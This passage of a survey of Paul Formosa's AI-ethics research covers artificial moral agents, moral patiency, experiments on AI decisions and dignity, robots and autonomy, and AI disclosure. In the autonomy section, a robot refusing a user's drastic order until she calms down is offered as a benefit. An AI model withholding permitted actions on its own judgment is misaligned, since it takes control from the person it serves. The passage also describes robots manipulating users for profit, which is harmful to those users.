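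Other supporters of AMAs are more cautious here. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains individual replies from eight authors to the same critics. Two of them, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, may want to keep humans in charge where people disagree about the ethics. A good reason for this is that a driver makes a disputed choice once and can answer for it, whereas a manufacturer could build that choice into every car it sells.

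### Two reasons in favour

Formosa and Ryan then defend seven reasons for building AMAs, including that the machines would prevent harm and could become morally better than us.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that we already know how to keep dangerous machines from causing harm. We put guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, and we keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. Even a machine in a life-and-death setting need not have a moral role. Corti, an AI that listens to emergency calls, warns the operator about a possible heart attack but leaves the decision to them.

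Formosa and Ryan agree about lift doors and Corti, but think safety is not enough in three kinds of case:

- The machine would allow harm by doing nothing, as when someone falls into a river near a robot.
- It has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as when a robot nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medication.

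They think the machine needs to make the moral judgement when there is no time to ask a human, or some other good reason not to. The third case is the strongest, because a robot that considered only safety would keep pressing the patient to take the pills. The river case is weaker, since designers could give a robot a rescue function without any ethics.

Machines do not get tired or lose their tempers, so some argue that they could be morally better than us. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" assumes a standard of moral truth that we may not have, that good judgement may need emotions, and that we would lose our own moral skills if we left decisions to machines.

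Formosa and Ryan return to the example of the car. A driver with a split second to choose between hitting a tree and hitting a child acts on instinct. A machine could have time to consider the moral reasons, and they think this is better whether or not moral realism is true. They are right that realism is unnecessary, as Formosa's constructivism illustrates. But considering more reasons does not guarantee a better choice, and we would still need a standard to judge whether the car had chosen well.

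On emotions, they suggest that a machine could have something that works like guilt without feeling it. They take the loss of moral skills more seriously, but think people would still exercise these skills in their relationships, in deciding how to live, and through literature and video games. An AMA could also advise people and leave the decision to them.

Formosa and Ryan make a good case against banning all AMAs. Their arguments are weaker against the moratorium that van Wynsberghe and Robbins actually proposed, which would stop sales and let research continue. For example, Formosa and Ryan point out that one AMA in a laboratory would not erode anybody's moral skills, but the moratorium would allow that AMA.

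### An Aristotelian objection

By 2021, neo-Aristotelian critics had raised a deeper objection. For Aristotle, a voluntary action begins with an agent's own desires and knowledge, and moral agents act for the sake of a good human life. The critics argue that a machine has no life of its own to live well and can only find the best means to goals that someone else sets. In their view it is a tool, which we judge by what it produces, and calling it "ethical" is confusing. They also deny that cars and robot nurses will inevitably face moral choices, because we could pass laws that keep humans in charge.

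The last point is a fair challenge to the examples in *Making Moral Machines*. The main objection is partly about terminology, since a level 3 AMA need not be conscious or deserve praise or blame. But the objection shows how much Formosa and Ryan leave out when they define a moral agent by what it can do.

### What has changed since 2020

Most bots in 2020 worked in a single area, so Formosa and Ryan expected the first artificial moral agents (AMAs) to do the same. They thought general-purpose AMAs were further off because these seemed to need common sense and an understanding of natural language, which might require human-level AI.

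Language models have made these assumptions out of date. A single model can now discuss medical treatment, privacy and the laws of war in ordinary language, and can act on its conclusions by using other software. Such a model comes close to the 2020 definition of a level 3b AMA, provided that its moral reasoning actually guides what it does. Formosa and Ryan also set aside fears about human extinction, partly because level 3a machines do not need general intelligence. That reason is weaker now that the AI people use is not limited to one domain. Whether a machine could be conscious is still as disputed as it was in 2020.

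### Could a moral machine have moral standing?

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025), Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore build on the 2020 article to ask whether we could owe anything to an AMA. They argue that current AI has no genuine agency or autonomy, but that a future machine might be a moral agent in a limited sense without being conscious. In their view, such a machine would not be a moral patient, so nobody would owe it moral duties. The paper came out as a book chapter, *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency*, in 2026.

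They begin with basic agency, which even a bacterium has. It moves towards food and away from danger, adjusting as it goes, without being conscious. They argue that AI systems only pursue objectives that people have given them. Full autonomy requires much more, including the ability to question one's own values. They compare current AI to a person who grew up under severe oppression with values imposed by others, except that the AI cannot examine those values critically.

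Formosa and colleagues' claims that language models do not adapt to new contexts and that AI performs impressively only in narrow domains are out of date. Current models work across many domains and change their plans when something fails. The point about imposed goals is stronger, but a bacterium did not choose its goals either. The difference seems to be that a bacterium's goals serve its own survival. That fits the enactive approach they favour, which ties agency to a living body's interactions with its environment.

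They then turn to moral agency. On the traditional view, all moral agents are moral patients and nothing else is. Many philosophers now count animals as patients too. A bear that steals food from campers is not to blame, but torturing it for fun would wrong the bear. Both views still assume that every moral agent is also a patient. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders called the idea of a moral agent that is not a patient "utterly unrealistic".

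Formosa and colleagues think an AMA could be that exception. A machine built with the hybrid approach might, without being conscious, identify moral considerations, weigh them and act on the result in many new situations, which could amount to limited moral agency. A moral patient, however, must be conscious of its interests going well or badly, though it need not have feelings. A Vulcan like those in *Star Trek*, but with no feelings at all, could still be aware that someone had frustrated its plans. Nobody could wrong a machine without consciousness, however well it reasoned about ethics, because it would lack this awareness. We might still treat it well as a precaution or for our own sake.

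They present this as a possibility and admit that the link between consciousness and moral patiency needs more defence. Anyone who thinks that moral deliberation itself requires consciousness will reject the example from the start.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with Formosa's 2017 view that a capacity for morality gives a being status dignity. If a machine without consciousness had that capacity, we would owe it respect. Formosa could reply that limited moral agency does not include the ability to do something because it is right. But then the machine would not be a moral agent in Kant's sense, and a Kantian could still hold that every moral agent is a moral patient.

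## How AI affects human dignity and autonomy

Two colleagues from outside philosophy worked with Formosa on much of his research into how AI affects people. Sarah Bankins, a management researcher at Macquarie Business School, brought knowledge of what employees expect from the people and organisations they work with. Deborah Richards, a computer scientist at Macquarie, also worked with him on the cybersecurity ethics games.

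### Robots at work and the Facebook award

Bankins and Formosa's first paper about robots was *When AI meets PC* (2019), which came out in a journal issue in 2020. "PC" means psychological contract, an employee's unspoken beliefs about what they and their employer owe each other. Researchers had already extended the idea to team members and clients, and Bankins and Formosa extended it to social robots, which can talk with people, use gestures and appear to have emotions. Such robots do not expect favours in return, and Formosa later cited the paper for the worry that people who get used to one-sided relationships may become worse at give and take with other humans.

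Facebook, now Meta, helped to pay for the next stage. In June 2020 it gave a project called "AI decisions with dignity" one of eight awards for research on AI ethics in the Asia Pacific, according to Meta Research's *Facebook announces award recipients of the Ethics in AI Research Initiative* (2020). Bankins was the principal investigator, and the team included Richards, Formosa and Yannick Griep of Radboud University in the Netherlands. Facebook's partners in the scheme were a research centre at the University of Hong Kong and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner. The researchers describe the money as an unrestricted gift and say the funders had no influence on the research or how they reported it. Facebook had a commercial interest in how people feel about AI decisions, but the results were not favourable to AI.

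### Two experiments on AI decisions

The team measured interactional justice, which is the extent to which people feel a decision maker treated them with dignity and respect. People can feel disrespected even when they accept that the procedure and outcome were fair.

In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) asked people to imagine working for a fictional company called Triton. In one scenario, they badly want a place on a training course. Either their manager or an AI algorithm analyses data on their skills and past training and decides whether to recommend them for it. Other scenarios covered hiring, bonuses, work allocation, promotion and firing, making 24 versions. The team recruited 638 North American adults and kept the 446 who passed every attention check. Each read up to three scenarios.

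In *Medical AI and human dignity* (2022), Formosa, Wendy Rogers and colleagues used the same design for health care. The experiment had 20 scenarios, and 478 of the 743 people recruited passed enough attention checks to stay in. In some scenarios, a health professional or an AI app decided whether a patient had an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer. In others, the professional or the app decided whether the patient would get a kidney or a ventilator.

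Both experiments used the same five-point scales for respectful treatment and for feeling dehumanised, for example feeling treated "as if I were an object". These are the average scores:

| Decision | Personnel: respect | Personnel: dehumanised | Diagnosis: respect | Diagnosis: dehumanised | Allocation: respect | Allocation: dehumanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, by a human | 3.88 | 2.53 | 3.69 | 2.50 | 3.55 | 2.62 |
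| Good, by an AI | 3.29 | 3.42 | 3.39 | 3.17 | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| Bad, by a human | 3.06 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 2.78 | 3.06 | 3.01 |
| Bad, by an AI | 2.92 | 3.62 | 3.14 | 3.26 | 2.80 | 3.52 |

Formosa and colleagues call the preference for human decision makers a "human bias" and the preference for good results an "outcome bias". In the personnel experiment, participants found a favorable decision by an AI more respectful than an unfavorable one by a human, so the result mattered more than who decided. When the decision was unfavorable, they rated the AI and the manager about equally respectful.

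Dehumanisation followed a different pattern. In all three settings, people felt more dehumanised by a good AI decision than by a bad human one. In their practical advice, Bankins and colleagues wrongly say that good AI decisions led to less dehumanisation than bad decisions by either a human or an AI. Their own averages support this only for bad AI decisions. An employer who relied on that advice might think that staff would not mind being chosen by an algorithm if they got the promotion.

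Formosa and colleagues conclude that in medicine, people care more about who decides when the decision is a diagnosis, and more about the result when it is how to allocate a scarce resource. The scores for respect fit this conclusion. Patients felt more respected by a human than by an AI whichever diagnosis they got, but when the decision was about kidneys or ventilators, only the result significantly affected how respected they felt. Participants often took tests and questions as a sign that their symptoms were being taken seriously, even when an app asked the questions.

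But the contrast depends partly on what counts as a good result. The researchers classed a diagnosis as good because it explains the patient's symptoms, yet some participants were glad to hear that they did not have skin cancer. This mixed reaction would weaken the outcome bias for diagnosis but not for ventilators, since getting a ventilator you need is clearly good.

Participants in both experiments were also imagining how they would feel, and the scenarios gave little information about how the decision maker had weighed the data. A patient whose doctor or app explained the decision might react differently.

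### Feeling respected and being respected

The researchers did not measure respect in Kant's sense. Under the Formula of Humanity, whether someone uses you as a mere means depends on what they do and why, and you may never notice. For example, a baker whose customer secretly does not intend to pay feels well treated until the payment is due. People can also feel disrespected when nobody has wronged them, as a patient might when the last ventilator fairly goes to someone else.

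In the personnel experiment, everyone read about the same kinds of data, but people who got good news were about twice as likely to praise the decision as data-driven. Those who got bad news were more likely to complain that the data were wrong or incomplete. Because of this outcome bias, a company that used such scores to check whether its AI respected staff could raise the scores just by approving more requests.

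Neither article explicitly distinguishes feeling respected from being respected. Bankins and colleagues come close when they warn that the outcome can cloud people's judgement of how a decision was made. They also report that some participants rejected the question because they thought an algorithm cannot treat anyone with respect or disrespect. This view accounted for about 13% of the themes in comments on AI decisions, but only 2% to 3% in comments on human ones. Formosa's later claim that current AI has no genuine agency supports this view. Any disrespect would have to come from the people who built the system or chose to use it.

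Formosa and colleagues use Kant's ethics to explain the common complaint about being "reduced to a number". Kant distinguished things that have a price, and can be replaced by an equivalent, from persons, who have dignity and are irreplaceable. An AI that scores patients and compares their totals seems to treat the patients as things with a price.

This is a claim about respect itself, but it applies to more than AI. A doctor who ranks patients with a points system does the same thing, and participants also complained of being treated as numbers when humans allocated the ventilators. If the objection is sound, it applies to the scoring rule, whoever uses it. It would also count against almost any way of choosing between patients other than a lottery, since almost all of them compare patients somehow.

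Feelings still matter on Formosa's Kantian view, because poor treatment can damage the self-esteem that people need to act morally. An AI that regularly makes people feel like objects could therefore harm them even if nobody intended disrespect.

### Assistive and autonomous medical AI

Formosa discussed the medical experiment with Molloy (2022) in *How can humans keep their dignity, when handing decisions over to AI?* He said people generally prefer assistive AI, which helps a clinician decide, to autonomous AI, which decides without one. He thought a patient might feel dehumanised if an AI recorded their symptoms, diagnosed them and chose the treatment. It could feel quite different if a doctor listened to the symptoms, sent the data to the AI and explained the results in person.

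That is plausible, but his own experiment did not test it, because every scenario had either a human or an AI in charge. The evidence comes from other research that Formosa and colleagues cite, such as a Dutch survey in which people opposed letting AI read mammograms alone but somewhat supported using it as a second reader.

Molloy also reports that people worried less about AI allocating resources, such as specialist appointments, if they got what they wanted. But the experiment was about kidneys and ventilators, and participants thought a human was a more appropriate decision maker than an AI whether or not they received the kidney or ventilator.

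Formosa did not think a human was always better, since patients who fear judgement, for instance over mental illness or a disease caused by smoking, might be more comfortable with an AI. He also warned that doctors who hand over diagnosis may lose the skill, which could eventually make the technology less safe, presumably because they would miss its mistakes. For him, this raised the wider question of which ethical decisions people should give to machines.

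### Can a robot make someone more autonomous?

In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, Formosa (2021) examines what people lose when they hand decisions to a machine. A machine is autonomous to the extent that it can act on inputs from its surroundings without a human directing it in real time. Formosa argues that it is too simple to see delegating a decision to an AI as zero-sum, with the person losing some autonomy and the AI gaining some. He attributes this view to Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls, who worried that growing machine autonomy might undermine human autonomy.

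To judge how AI affects human autonomy, Formosa first needs an account of autonomy, and philosophers offer two main kinds. On procedural theories, autonomy depends on how you arrive at a choice. Harry Frankfurt held that you act autonomously if you act on desires that you want to have. Critics give the example of a 1950s housewife who sincerely endorses the norm that she should obey her husband, because her upbringing has left her unable to see what is wrong with it. She seems to meet Frankfurt's condition without being autonomous. Defenders of substantive theories avoid this result by requiring people to act on the right values, such as the equal dignity of all rational agents, but they then have to show which values are right.

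Both kinds of theory usually include two conditions, competency and authenticity. Competency requires skills such as critical reflection and imagination, and attitudes such as self-respect and self-trust. Authenticity requires that your values and desires are your own and not the result of manipulation or oppression. Formosa adds that people need worthwhile options, and borrows Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can only choose whether to eat, sleep or scratch his left ear.

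According to Formosa, robots could improve people's autonomy by helping them pursue more valuable ends, strengthening their competencies and making their choices more authentic.

His main example is Sally, an elderly woman who cannot move around by herself. She wants tea while she reads her novel, and a robot that makes it lets her pursue an end she could not pursue before. If the robot also encourages her and appears to value her decisions, her self-trust and self-respect may grow. The evidence for this is thin, but Formosa cites an experiment in which rejection by a robot lowered people's self-esteem, so a robot's apparent opinion can affect how people see themselves. The robot could also make her choices more authentic by pointing out a bias in her reasoning, or by refusing to carry out a drastic order until she has calmed down.

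Formosa also lists five ways in which robots could harm autonomy. His examples of these are mostly about other people, but they could all happen to Sally:

- **Fewer valuable ends:** The robot decides which phone calls she should know about, so she no longer makes that choice herself.
- **Worse competencies:** She relies on it for so many decisions that she stops trusting herself to make them.
- **Less authentic choices:** She censors herself because it may be sending recordings to the manufacturer, or it filters what she hears to suit an advertiser.
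- **More vulnerable autonomy:** A faulty software update stops it working properly, and she can no longer do things she had come to rely on it for.
- **Disrespect:** It detects that she is depressed and uses this to sell her an upgrade, so its makers treat her as a mere means.

Formosa's case against the zero-sum view is clearest if we imagine that Sally's robot has no autonomy. She would have to steer it across the room by remote control and could not read while doing so. She would have more control over the robot but would spend her time on something she does not value. If the robot finds its own way, both Sally and the robot have more autonomy.

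This works because steering a robot is unimportant to Sally. Formosa thinks people do lose autonomy when they delegate important decisions, such as whom to date or which school their child should attend. They lose some even if they asked the robot to decide and it chose well. There may still be good reasons to delegate, but the loss of autonomy counts against doing so.

The tea example refutes the claim that every gain for a machine is a loss for a person. A critic could reply that Sally governed her own life just as much before, and was only less able to get what she wanted. Formosa's answer depends on his view that autonomy requires worthwhile options as well as self-government. His claim about important decisions also fits poorly with procedural theories. If a father, after careful thought, sincerely wants a robot to choose his child's school, he seems to pass Frankfurt's test. To explain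 what the father has lost, Formosa must also hold that autonomy includes control over the important parts of one's own life.

Someone who delegates hundreds of small decisions may also get out of practice at deciding, even if no single decision matters much. Formosa describes Sam, a businessman whose robot picks his shirt and tie and orders his taxi, which gives him time to read documents before a meeting. Formosa accepts that how often people delegate matters, as does the importance of the decisions, and he wants users to learn to watch both.

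Keeping a person formally in charge may not protect them. Some robots act only when asked, some act unless the user stops them, and some leave the user no say. Formosa warns that people tend to rely too much on automated advice, so a user who always accepts a robot's suggestion has little more control than one who cannot refuse. Assistive medical AI could raise the same problem if doctors approve whatever it recommends.

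Formosa considered only robots with limited autonomy in particular settings, and set aside artificial general intelligence because he did not expect it soon. With today's general-purpose models, one assistant could make Sally's tea, manage her money and advise her on medical treatment. Formosa's distinction between trivial and important decisions still applies, but Sally would have to separate them herself because the design of the machine no longer does so.

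### Who wrote this?

Formosa's current Discovery Project, "Generative AI and Creative Industries: Ethical, Legal and Work Implications", is about AI that produces text, images and other content. Macquarie University lists Bankins, R. Matulionyte and R. Milliere as chief investigators alongside him, and A. Strowel as a partner investigator.

The university also links *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026) to the project. In that study, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed each participant a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work, supposedly from someone called JT. They then said that JT had written it alone, used an AI tool to refine it, or left all the writing to AI. The main analysis covers only the 547 of 642 participants who correctly remembered who had written the text, but including everyone did not change the results.

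Participants rated JT's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale, averaging about 5.6 for the human-written texts and 4.1 for the AI-written ones. They also found the AI-written texts less authentic and were less likely to use them to form their own opinions. Sahebi and colleagues call this the "AI penalty".

Participants rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.40 out of 7, yet they trusted JT less when they learned that AI was involved. Sahebi and colleagues call this the "disclosure paradox" and worry that it rewards people for hiding their use of AI. The participants did not seem aware that disclosure made them less trusting. When asked how they would view a text whose author disclosed help from AI, their average answer was 4.17, where 4 was neutral.

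The paradox is weaker for people who only get some help from AI. In the work email, trust in JT was 5.53 when he wrote alone and 5.38 when he used AI to refine the text, not a significant difference. On social media, trust fell from 5.59 to 4.80. An employee who admits to polishing an email with AI therefore seems to risk little trust, though readers found AI-assisted texts somewhat less authentic overall.

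The study also doesn't show how much writers gain by not disclosing AI use, because the researchers told every participant who had written the text. Readers who aren't told may suspect AI anyway, and they may be even harsher if they later learn that the author hid it.

### Global justice and regulation

The experiments concern people who receive AI's decisions and messages. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, Sahebi and Formosa (2025) also consider the people whose labour and resources make AI possible, many of whom live in low- and middle-income countries. These countries supply minerals and cheap labour, and the mining damages their environment. Some of the workers are traumatised by their work. Sahebi and Formosa fear that these countries will miss out on many of AI's benefits.

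They assess these harms with Nussbaum's capabilities approach and conclude that AI makes it harder for people around the world to reach the threshold of health, practical reason and other capabilities that a life of dignity requires. On Formosa's earlier reading of Nussbaum, this would not reduce anyone's status dignity.

Sahebi and Formosa acknowledge that mining and low wages are problems in many industries. They think AI adds problems of its own, including AI weapons and AI tools that work poorly in many languages.

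They also object that the European Union, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China set AI standards that other countries have to follow in practice but had little or no say in. This would be unfair even if the standards were good.

In his 2021 paper on robots, Formosa takes a moderate position on regulation. He thinks too little can harm users and make people reluctant to adopt new technology, while too much can stifle innovation and limit choice. He wants regulation to be stricter where robots cause more harm. He makes no detailed proposals, though he thinks privacy probably needs regulation because companies may not protect it otherwise. For manipulation, he relies more on educating users and on designers choosing prompts that make people think rather than prompts that influence them without their noticing. This is a lot to expect of designers whose employers may profit from the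 manipulation.
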